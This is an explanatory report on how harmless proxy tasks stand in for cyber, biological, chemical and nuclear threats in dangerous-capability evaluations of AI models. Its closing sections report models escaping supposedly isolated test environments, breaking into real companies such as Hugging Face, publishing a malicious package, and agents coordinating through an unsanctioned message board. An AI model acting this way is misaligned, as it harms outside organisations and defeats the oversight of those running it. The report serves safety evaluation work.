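# How closely harmless tests and training data can stand in for real cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear threats

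## What a proxy is and how it can differ from the real task

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause severe harm. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before a release, often with outside testers, and use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs. Much of this work concerns cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Evaluators would learn most by watching someone attempt the harmful act with the model's help, but they cannot responsibly arrange that. Instead, they set a harmless task that resembles the harmful one, usually called a proxy, and use the result to estimate how much the model could help with the real act.

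### Why evaluators use substitutes

Evaluators use proxies partly for ethical and security reasons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a "proxy task challenge" in which nobody can safely measure performance at building a biological weapon, but performance on a safe substitute does not always predict what people would achieve in the real case. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), expense as well as ethics can rule out an end-to-end test. The capability may also be so abstract that evaluators must work out in detail who might attack, and how, before they can write a test.

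Cybersecurity tests can use a copy of a real program instead of a harmless stand-in. Attacking that copy on an isolated machine harms no one as long as the isolation holds. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations had found a way onto the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the incident and concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories, and that evaluators should not try to make them do so after such failures.

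### The terms, in one example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone with little laboratory training produce a dangerous virus. Producing that virus is the target task. The evaluator instead has novices do comparable work on a harmless virus. This exercise is a test proxy, a harmless task used to measure what the model can do. Its proxy fidelity is how closely it matches the target task in the ways that determine success.

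The model may not perform at its best at first because it refuses, lacks a search tool, or has had little practice at this kind of problem. Elicitation is the work of getting its best performance through prompting, tools or further training. If the evaluator trains the model on harmless virology material in place of the dangerous material an attacker might use, the harmless material is a training proxy.

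Elicitation can greatly change a result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a benchmark's examples of a common type of software flaw. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, and it then exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

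Back in the virus example, a good result for novices who use the model means little until the evaluator knows how they would have done without it. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance due to the model, compared with other resources such as the internet. A second group therefore does the same work with the internet alone. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio as the measure:

U = HAI / H

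Here HAI is how well people perform with the model, and H is how well they perform without it. If 10 of 50 novices succeed unaided and 20 of 50 succeed with the model, U is 2. If nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign of a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny. They also recommend a third condition, in which the model works alone, to show whether the person contributes anything.

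The ratio is easy to read but doesn't show the absolute success rates. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 2 in 100 gives the same U as a rise from 40 in 100 to 80 in 100. In a small study, an H of zero may also be due to chance.

If the novices with the model do no better than the others, the developer may make an inability claim, arguing that the model is safe to release because it cannot give this kind of help. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to structured arguments that an AI system is safe, breaks such a claim into parts: the proxy tasks must reflect the dangerous ability, the model must fail them even after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning must be a reliable way to bring the ability out. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples.

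Papers differ on how closely a proxy must be linked to the real task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyber, requires proxy tasks that are feasible to run and on which performance correlates with the capability of interest. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by Barnett and Thiergart, sets a stricter condition: success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. Failure at the proxy implies failure at the dangerous task only if this condition holds. For example, if a dangerous virus can be made without the step that the harmless exercise tests, failing the exercise does not rule out making the virus.

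The stricter condition seems right for claiming that a model lacks an ability. Stronger models tend to do better at most things, so a proxy and its target can correlate well across many models even when one particular model fails the proxy and succeeds at the target. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that before evaluators extend a proxy to a dissimilar target, they check that it predicts performance on similar safe tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. A proxy at that level accounts for about a quarter of the variation in performance, which may be enough to rank models roughly but is weak evidence that a model cannot do something.

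### Six respects in which a proxy can differ from its target

A test can be realistic in some ways but not in others. Most of the differences that matter in the four domains are of six kinds. The examples below come mostly from two system cards, which are reports on testing and safeguards that developers publish with a model. They are OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

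1. The knowledge needed. One OpenAI test plants errors in well-known published laboratory protocols, whereas real work may depend on protocols that nobody has put online.
2. The environment. ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, uses a real browser's JavaScript engine with its ordinary defences, but not the complete browser around it.
3. The way success is scored. The automatic grader in one of Anthropic's DNA-design tests may reject approaches that could work and pass designs that would not function biologically.
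4. The length of the task. An Anthropic planning exercise on a hypothetical engineered crop disease gave its teams 16 hours, far less than a weapons programme would take.
5. The opposition met. CVE-Bench has models attack web applications in a sandbox, where no security team is watching for repeated attempts.
6. The physical materials and skills required. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a test in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, but only in simulation.

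The first and last items both involve tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down or that a person can learn only by doing. OpenAI has separate questions for each half of that definition. Its tacit-knowledge questions require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Only people who have tried the procedure know the answers to its troubleshooting questions.

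A proxy is often easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others. ExploitBench makes the task easier by giving the model a short description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, which an attacker looking for a new flaw would not have. OpenAI made CVE-Bench harder by withholding the applications' source code, which an attacker targeting widely used open-source software could download. Evaluators therefore need to record whether each difference makes the proxy easier or harder, and by how much.

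The differences can also reverse an evaluation's conclusion. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, the test on published protocols and a second one built from protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score on each test as an indicative threshold. Sol scored 43.5% on the published protocols, below the 54% threshold, and 48.0% on the unpublished ones, above the 36.4% threshold. An evaluator with only the first test might have concluded that the model fell short of strong experts. The comparison is imperfect because different people wrote the questions and different experts set the two baselines, but the more worrying result came from the test that requires knowledge closer to that used in real work.

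In cyber, the same model showed the opposite pattern. Sol solved 96.7% of OpenAI's set of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared program to find a hidden string. OpenAI then gave Sol real, widely deployed software and let it work for days. Sol found credible flaws but did not produce a complete working attack. The second test is closer to the real task in environment, length and scoring, so an evaluator cannot tell which of these differences caused the drop.

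A written proxy can mislead most when the real task is physical work. CSIS contrasts two studies of AI help with laboratory work. In one, a model greatly raised non-experts' odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. In the other, a laboratory trial, AI help had no significant effect on whether participants completed the work.

### How a test proxy and a training proxy fail separately

A score depends on both the test and the state of the model being tested, and either can be bad even when the other is good.

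Refusals are the simplest example of how a test score can differ from a model's ability. OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting has an expert baseline of 80%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 83.8% when it counted them all as right, so whether the model beat the baseline depended on how refusals were scored. Counting every refusal as right probably overstates the model's ability, but the gap shows how much ability a test can miss when a model refuses to answer.

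The usual remedy is a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse requests. Anthropic used one from earlier in training for its red-teaming and its tests on known biological weapons, and found that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, covers several variants of one underlying model, including one with no biological safeguards and others with the full set that ordinary users get. This lets the tester examine ability and safeguards separately.

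Poor training material causes a less obvious problem. If the harmless virology material in the earlier example consists of textbook summaries, the model may learn to write better summaries but remain bad at working out why an experiment failed. A carefully run laboratory trial would then find little uplift, and the developer might conclude that the model is weak when the training material was at fault. *Safety Cases* proposes that red-teamers, people who probe a model for dangerous behaviour, carry out the proxy tasks themselves and train the model on records of their work. This makes the training proxy closely match the test, but only where people can already do the task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can train a model on examples that do not exist, such as kinds of software flaw that humans have yet to discover.

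The reverse failure occurs when the model is well prepared but the test does not measure the right thing. Anthropic has said it is increasingly concerned that the results of its DNA-design test are "not meaningful proxies" for whether the designs would work, and it intends to retire the test. Better fine-tuning could raise the model's score on that test without making the score more informative.

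Training data and tests can also fail as proxies together. If an evaluator trains a model on capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs) and then tests it on CTFs, the score may rise because the model has learned the conventions of the exercise. The result is then a false or exaggerated alarm.

### The thresholds that the tests serve

Developers run these tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability level at which they have promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets such levels for a few "tracked categories", including biological and chemical capabilities, and cybersecurity.

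The lower level is High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition for biology and chemistry, under which a model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create known threats. This assistance is judged against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

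The upper level is Critical. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, develop working exploits of all severity levels for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

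Anthropic's two thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them. It reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so anyone comparing results from different years needs to know which wording applied.

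These definitions require different proxies. The High threshold in biology and CB-1 concern novices following known procedures, so an evaluator can build a harmless equivalent of a procedure and see whether people complete it. CB-2 involves experts doing original work, which has no answer key. None of the four thresholds covers nuclear weapons.

Developers no longer make several of the inability claims. In July 2026, OpenAI ruled out Critical cyber capability for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had failed against real software. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that level for its next model, Astra. By September, expert-led testing had shown that Astra reached that level, as InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported. The model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working exploits. OpenAI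 now rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, but still claims that they fall short of CB-2.

That claim rests partly on harmless planning exercises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from exercises on rare-earth metals and viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but objects that nobody has said what score would have put it above. *Safety case template for frontier AI* requires the evaluator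 to justify the choice of task and, separately, the pass mark, ideally with experiments that show how real-world actors score.

### What evaluators can draw on in each domain

How closely a proxy can match the real task depends first on what the evaluator can obtain. In the table, "restricted" means owners or regulators limit access, "classified" means a government keeps the material secret, and "unwritten" means tacit knowledge. Rules on weapons, computer misuse, exports and state secrets also set hard limits on what an evaluator may possess, attempt or publish.

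| Domain | Open | Restricted | Classified | Unwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Much deployed software, known flaws, practice challenges | Private code, company networks, flaws awaiting a fix | Government networks and state attack tools | Judgement about which leads are worth pursuing |
| Biology | Research papers and common protocols | Dangerous organisms, unpublished protocols, specialised laboratories | Some government threat assessments | Hands-on technique and the diagnosis of failed experiments |
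| Chemistry | General chemistry and toxicology | Controlled chemicals and industrial process details | Records of past state weapons programmes | Experience of handling and of larger-scale production |
| Nuclear | Basic physics and published history | Fissile material and export-controlled technology | Weapon designs and most test data | Working experience inside weapons programmes |

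## Cyber: building test targets that match real systems

A proxy can come closest to its target in cyber, because the evaluator can test the model on a copy of the real program. A copied web server runs the same code as the servers in use, so an attack that works on the copy should work on any server with the same version and settings. The evaluator restores the original state after each attempt and can repeat the test as often as the budget allows.

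Scoring can also be automatic, which lets software repeat it thousands of times without an expert's opinion. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Fudan University, hides a random string in an application's database and checks whether the model's attack can read it. On networks of several machines, it checks whether the model has left a marker file on each one. If a task calls for full control, the marker must be in a folder reserved for the administrator.

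The program's surroundings are much harder to copy. A real server belongs to an organisation with employees, old settings that nobody remembers choosing, and perhaps a security team. A test on a single program can be almost exact, but it covers only a small part of an attack. To test a whole attack, the evaluator also has to make up a realistic organisation around the program.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

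CTFs take few resources to run and are easy to mark, so they are useful for comparing many models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of 96 short cyber tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need, which is more than ten years for the hardest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of these tasks to compare models that anyone can download with closed models, which stay on a developer's servers. The best downloadable model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as the strongest closed models released four months before it.

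Most CTFs are now too easy for the best models. The set on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% was already a replacement, made up of 63 challenges that OpenAI had picked because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, seldom solved them. Two months later, OpenAI retired the set. Scores near the maximum can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that early comparisons between GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview relied on nearly saturated benchmarks. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but those scores barely showed it.

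A CTF's author plants the flaw and makes sure that someone can find it, so the solver never has to decide whether a target is worth the effort. In Sol's trial on real software, however, the main bottleneck was judging which leads deserved a lot of work and which were harmless crashes.

CTFs still help to rank models. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below Critical and extended that conclusion to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, partly because they scored lower than Sol on the CTFs. This is a sensible use of a weak proxy if models rank in the same order on CTFs as on real targets.

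### Known flaws in real programs

A more realistic test uses programs that people actually run. The web half of AgentCyberRange has 15 such programs, including the publishing system WordPress, and together they contain 110 flaws. Of these, 56 were already public and 18 were zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's makers had not known about. Liu and colleagues planted the other 36 behind ordinary pages. In the basic version of the test, the model receives only the application's address and must find the flaws from outside.

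GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model of April 2026, did best of the six systems tested. It exploited 16.1% of the flaws in an average attempt and 28.2% in at least one of three attempts. Finding the right page was much of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. When the researchers told it which pages had flaws and of what type, its average rose to 33.0%. A test that gives the model the flaw's location therefore doesn't measure how well the model can find it.

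Real programs also contain flaws that nobody has listed. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular tool for AI-generated media, and got no credit for it in the main score. The limits of 150 steps and two hours probably lower the scores as well, since a real attacker could continue for weeks. Testing on public flaws may raise them, because a model could have read about those flaws in training.

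### Writing exploits against current software

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner did not intend, and writing one is often harder than finding the flaw. According to Anthropic, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough for Mythos Preview at its release in April 2026. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared over the following month. Anthropic used both, along with two tests of its own, to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 in September with the model's safeguards switched off.

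| Test | What the model receives | What it must do | Mythos 5.1's result | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, each with its fix | Reach up to 16 graded milestones, ending with running any code it likes | 11.80 milestones on average in uninterrupted runs | Finding the flaw; the rest of the browser |
| ExploitGym | 869 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, each with an input that triggers it | Run unauthorised code and read a secret | More successes than Mythos 5 | Finding the flaw |
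| Firefox 147 | 50 kinds of crash that an earlier Claude model had found | Read a secret and copy it elsewhere | 245 full exploits in 250 trials | Finding the crash; the browser's process sandbox |
| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, with no clue to any flaw | Find a flaw and build the core of an exploit | Top grade on 17 targets | Turning that core into a complete attack |

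The Firefox result is 98%, whereas 17 of about 830 is roughly 2%. The starting clue probably explains much of this gap, but not all of it, because the targets also differ. The Firefox figure is also weak evidence about attacks on an ordinary user's browser, because the test omits the process sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attacker who has taken over one part of the program.

Scoring models separately on finding and exploiting flaws shows that the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 is mostly in exploitation, which a single combined score could have hidden. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 made at least some progress in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Opus 5 (79.4%). But Opus 5 received the top grade only 4 times and built 131 Firefox exploits to Mythos 5.1's 245.

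Small choices in the set-up also change the scores. On ExploitBench, Anthropic ran a second version in which the test software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. This raised the average from 11.80 milestones to 12.61. Across both versions, the model achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs. On ExploitGym, a judge model checks that each exploit used the intended flaw, and Anthropic had the model under test judge its own exploits. An independent judge would make that score easier to trust.

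Tests built on real software have another problem: models may remember its publicly known flaws from training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that memory may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different old flaw in the same engine, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still achieved code execution far more often than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days, so its success came not only from memory but also from real ability. Developers will need a new set of flaws for each new model, because its training data may include the old ones.

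Astra's 100% and Mythos 5.1's 11.80 out of 16 are not comparable, because OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ended in code execution, while Anthropic averaged over all attempts. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which gives no credit for partial progress.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

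The rating depended on both benchmarks and a test in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra widely deployed, hardened software, including a browser and an operating system kernel. The model had source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not allow them to offer ideas or steer the research. This rule made the test fit the threshold, which concerns what a model can do without human intervention.

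Astra had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the build they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. This mistake shows how easily a copy can differ from the real system in a way that matters, even when the evaluator is using the same program. On the operating system, Astra got from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

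OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the rating on both the benchmarks and these trials. The definition requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI has publicly described only two such targets in any detail. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, set it 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

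The rating still seems reasonable. OpenAI was deciding whether to apply its strongest safeguards, and two complete exploits built without human guidance are strong evidence that the model needs them. The exploits are weaker evidence about the other route to Critical, a new kind of attack carried out from start to finish, which an evaluator needs a network to test.

### Emulated company networks

A cyber range lets evaluators test whether a model can link many steps of an attack. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It starts after the attacker has gained access to the network.

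In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested before its July release, completed it in 7 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For 7 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. OpenAI's card lists 2 successes for GPT-5.5, whereas AISI had reported 3.

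Another AISI range, Doing Life, has antivirus software on every machine and older, weaker protocols switched off. Sol never completed it but reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. The two ranges are of similar difficulty overall. An evaluator who recorded only complete attacks would report 70% on the other range and zero on Doing Life, and would miss how close Sol came to completing it. AISI concluded that Sol can attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone has already given it access and told it to attack. It added that real company networks are larger and more complex than its ranges.

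The network half of AgentCyberRange has eight networks with 156 machines. Of these, 113 are decoys that play no part in the attack, so a model must work out which machines matter. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks in an average attempt. The next best system, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 15.0%, excluding 12 runs in which it refused to continue. With detailed hints about the weaknesses, GPT-5.5 reached 46.3%. These percentages aren't comparable with AISI's, which count complete attacks rather than partial progress through a network.

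The failures are informative because simpler tests could not have produced them. On one network, the models broke into the company's internal wiki but did not search it properly for passwords. The rest of the planned route depended on those passwords, so the attack ended there. A CTF built around the wiki would have counted the break-in as a success.

Results also varied between runs. GPT-5.5 once attacked a service with a standard toolkit and failed, then in another run wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. A single failed run on a range is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. Even after many failed runs, the cause remains unclear. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

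### Networks that respond to the attacker

On most ranges, nobody reacts to the attack. Some of the AgentCyberRange networks add antivirus software, decoy services that record intruders, and an AI agent acting as a defender. When antivirus software deleted their malicious files, the models altered the files and soon regained access. They also set off the decoy services repeatedly and left warnings in the logs.

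*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) measured the effect of defence by running the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 model. Newer models would probably do better in both conditions.

The first comparison used two networks from an open-source platform, with an hour for each session. On the larger network, which has 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags when unopposed. With a defender on a single machine, the attacker still captured between 18 and 21 flags, depending on the defender's location. Defenders with control of every machine cut the number to zero by blocking so much network traffic that every server became unreachable. The score counted only flags, so it didn't penalize this outage, which a real company could rarely accept because its customers and staff need the servers.

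The researchers then moved to two professional training ranges and gave the defender a 30-minute head start. One range imitated a technology company. With no defender, the attacker took over 11 of its 13 machines in about four hours. Against a defender that also ran on Opus 4.6, it took over 6 in about twelve hours. This defender had changed the important passwords, but the monitoring system recorded the new ones and still had its factory passwords, so the attacker could read them there. Against a defender running on a smaller model, the attacker again took over 11 machines, in under five hours.

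The other range imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker took over no machines there against either defender, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the defenders. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the whole network, and took only 3 machines in its first session of about four hours. The defended runs lasted only about seven hours and under five hours. In the shorter run, the smaller model put many of its defences in the wrong place, and the researchers credit the result mainly to strong passwords and other protections already on the network.

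Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise the effect as cutting attacker success to between 0% and 55%. Those figures fit the strongest defences but not the single-machine defenders, which left the attacker with 60% to 70% of the flags, or the smaller model at the technology company. Each defender also had only one run on each professional range. Given how much results varied in AgentCyberRange, the exact figures deserve little weight. The broader finding, that the quality of the defence matters much more than whether there is one, looks sounder.

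### What ranges leave out

AISI says its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, among other things. A test without alert defenders is too easy, by an amount that depends on the victim. A good defender tripled the attacker's time at the imitation technology company, while a poor one did not noticeably slow the attacker, so an evaluator cannot correct an undefended score by a fixed amount. Simulated defenders can also make a test too hard if they start early, control every machine and face no penalty for shutting down the business.

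A real intruder who sets off alarms may lose access, waste a valuable exploit or face arrest. On most ranges, a model loses nothing by being detected, which also makes the test too easy. Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's short tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on those in evading detection. Noisy behaviour on an ordinary range is limited evidence that a model can't avoid detection, because it had no reason to be quiet. An evaluator could count the alerts in each run and report how often the model succeeded while staying below a set number.

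Leaving out the disorder of real networks can make a test too easy or too hard. Large companies have thousands of machines, poor records and many dead ends, so a tidy range with 20 machines makes the search too easy. But disorder also creates openings, such as forgotten accounts and reused passwords, so a range with one intended route may be harder to attack than a neglected real network with dozens. In its attack on the undefended imitation technology company, Opus 4.6 relied on default or reused passwords and legitimate administrative tools, and exploited no software flaws.

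Most company ranges contain no industrial equipment, which makes them too easy as proxies for attacks on power or water supplies. An attacker who controls the office computers still has to understand a physical process and interfere with it. AISI's Cooling Tower range tests some of this. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts. But it is a simulation, and a real plant may have mechanical safety devices that no software command can override. OpenAI lists disruption of industrial control systems among its catastrophic cyber scenarios, but none of the cyber tests in its Astra card target such a system.

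Other omissions make the tests too hard. AgentCyberRange excludes phishing and other deception of employees, attacks through suppliers, and abuse of cloud accounts, all of which a real attacker could use. Its two-hour limit is also short. Internet access would make tests more realistic, but it lets models look up answers. On a commercial practice network, one Opus 4.6 run captured 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers accepted only 14 because the model had downloaded published solutions. Internet access can also be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents acted against real people and organisations.

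### One intrusion as three different tests

EquifaxSmall, the smaller of the two open-source networks that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, simulates an intrusion into a company with two public web servers and four databases of personal information behind them. Both web servers have the same known flaw. The intruder enters through one of them, finds login keys there and uses them to reach the databases. The network has six machines and six flags.

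The table compares three versions of the test with the real intrusion. One is a hypothetical CTF in which a string is hidden on one of the web servers. The other two are EquifaxSmall without a defender and EquifaxSmall with a defender that controls all six machines. A score of 2 means a close match, 1 a partial match and 0 no match. "Easier" and "harder" mean easier or harder than the real intrusion. The scores are rough judgements, and another evaluator might change several of them.

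| Respect | CTF | Range | Defended range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | 1, easier: the solver knows there is a flaw | 2: the attacker must find the flaw and the route | 2: as on the range |
| Environment | 1, easier: the right program, but alone | 1, easier: a small, tidy network | 1, easier: the same small network |
| Scoring | 1, easier: breaking in is enough | 2: the attacker must reach the data | 1, harder: blocking legitimate users costs the defender nothing |
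| Length | 0, easier: one short step | 1, harder: the attacker has only an hour | 1, harder: the attacker has only an hour |
| Opposition | 0, easier: none | 0, easier: none | 1, harder: the defender controls every machine |
| Physical materials and skills | 2: none needed | 2: none needed | 2: none needed |

A single difference between a test target and a real system can decide the outcome, so adding up the columns would be a mistake. Without a defender, Opus 4.6 captured all six flags. With a defender on one of the two web servers, it entered through the other and captured four. When one defender controlled all six machines, the defender locked them down within three minutes and Opus 4.6 captured no flags. Opus 4.6 would very probably have solved the CTF too, since it had to break into a web server to get any further on the range.

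The same model attacking the same flaw can therefore score anything from 0 to 6 out of 6, depending on the defence. For a small firm with no security staff, the 6 is probably the better guide. The 0 is evidence of the model's inability only against networks whose defenders act within minutes and are willing to block nearly everything.

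## Cyber: checking test results against real systems

An evaluator can't learn from a cyber range alone whether EquifaxSmall is more like real companies with a defender or without one. Cyber has more evidence from outside test ranges on such questions than the other three domains have. Owners can invite models to attack their systems, criminals already use AI agents, and in 2026 several models broke into real companies during tests.

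### Flaws in live software

When a model finds an unknown flaw in software that people use, the software's maintainers, who have no stake in the model's score, can check it. A flaw that they confirm and fix is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI told the maintainers about both zero-days that Astra used on its newer browser benchmark. A report alone doesn't confirm a flaw, since the maintainers may still decide that it is harmless.

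AISI staff spent two weeks using models to search for faults in a staging version of AISI's own research platform, a duplicate for trying out changes. They found and fixed several real faults. One, which nobody had planted or previously noticed, let an attacker impersonate other users.

Industry-wide figures are harder to interpret. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in early November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). He credited AI with helping to find and fix flaws faster. The count doesn't show how many of the flaws were found by AI models, or how many an attacker could have used.

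Evaluators can also compare models with penetration testers, professionals whom an organisation pays to break into its network and report how they did it. If both attack the same working network, the professionals' results show how hard it is to break into. AISI's search had no group working without models, so it can't show how much the models added. Comparisons with penetration testers probably understate what a criminal could do, because the testers have to avoid damaging a network its owner still needs.

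### Attacks by people using AI agents

Martin reported on 24 November in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Three weeks earlier, officials had warned that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. The two statements are compatible because the attackers in the later report are not exploiting new flaws. According to the NCSC, standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The AI agents' advantages are speed, thoroughness, quick learning from failure and low cost.

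Ranges were a better guide to these attacks than exploit benchmarks, which do not test whether a model can take over a network through default or reused passwords. Success rates also leave out cost. Someone who runs an agent against 1,000 small firms can expect about 20 break-ins even if its success rate is only 2%, which would look weak in a test report.

The NCSC also describes the agents as noisy and easy to detect, at least for now. The lack of a penalty for detection is therefore probably not the only reason models are noisy on ranges, although a criminal attacking thousands of firms may also have little reason to be quiet.

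Agencies mostly learn of attacks that victims notice. Their reports can confirm that a skill works in practice, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that models do not have that skill.

### Tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an intrusion at Hugging Face that began in an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI had asked its models to carry out advanced exploitation, and they apparently targeted Hugging Face to get information they needed for the task. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated. noze recounts that agents facing an impossible task looked for a way out and ended up working together through an unsanctioned message board.

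The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. A fourth incident came to light in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, two days after AISI reported its own. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) covers both. Irregular, the company that later tested Astra, ran the tests in Meta's case and built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's cases. AISI's technical paper on its incident, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges.

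| Model under test | How it reached the internet | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Several OpenAI models | Broke out through an unknown flaw | Entered Hugging Face's production systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Misconfiguration | Took data from a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Misconfiguration | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
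| An internal Anthropic research model | Misconfiguration | Broke into one company's application |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Misconfiguration | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine |
| A Meta model | Misconfiguration | Exploited a flaw in another company's service |
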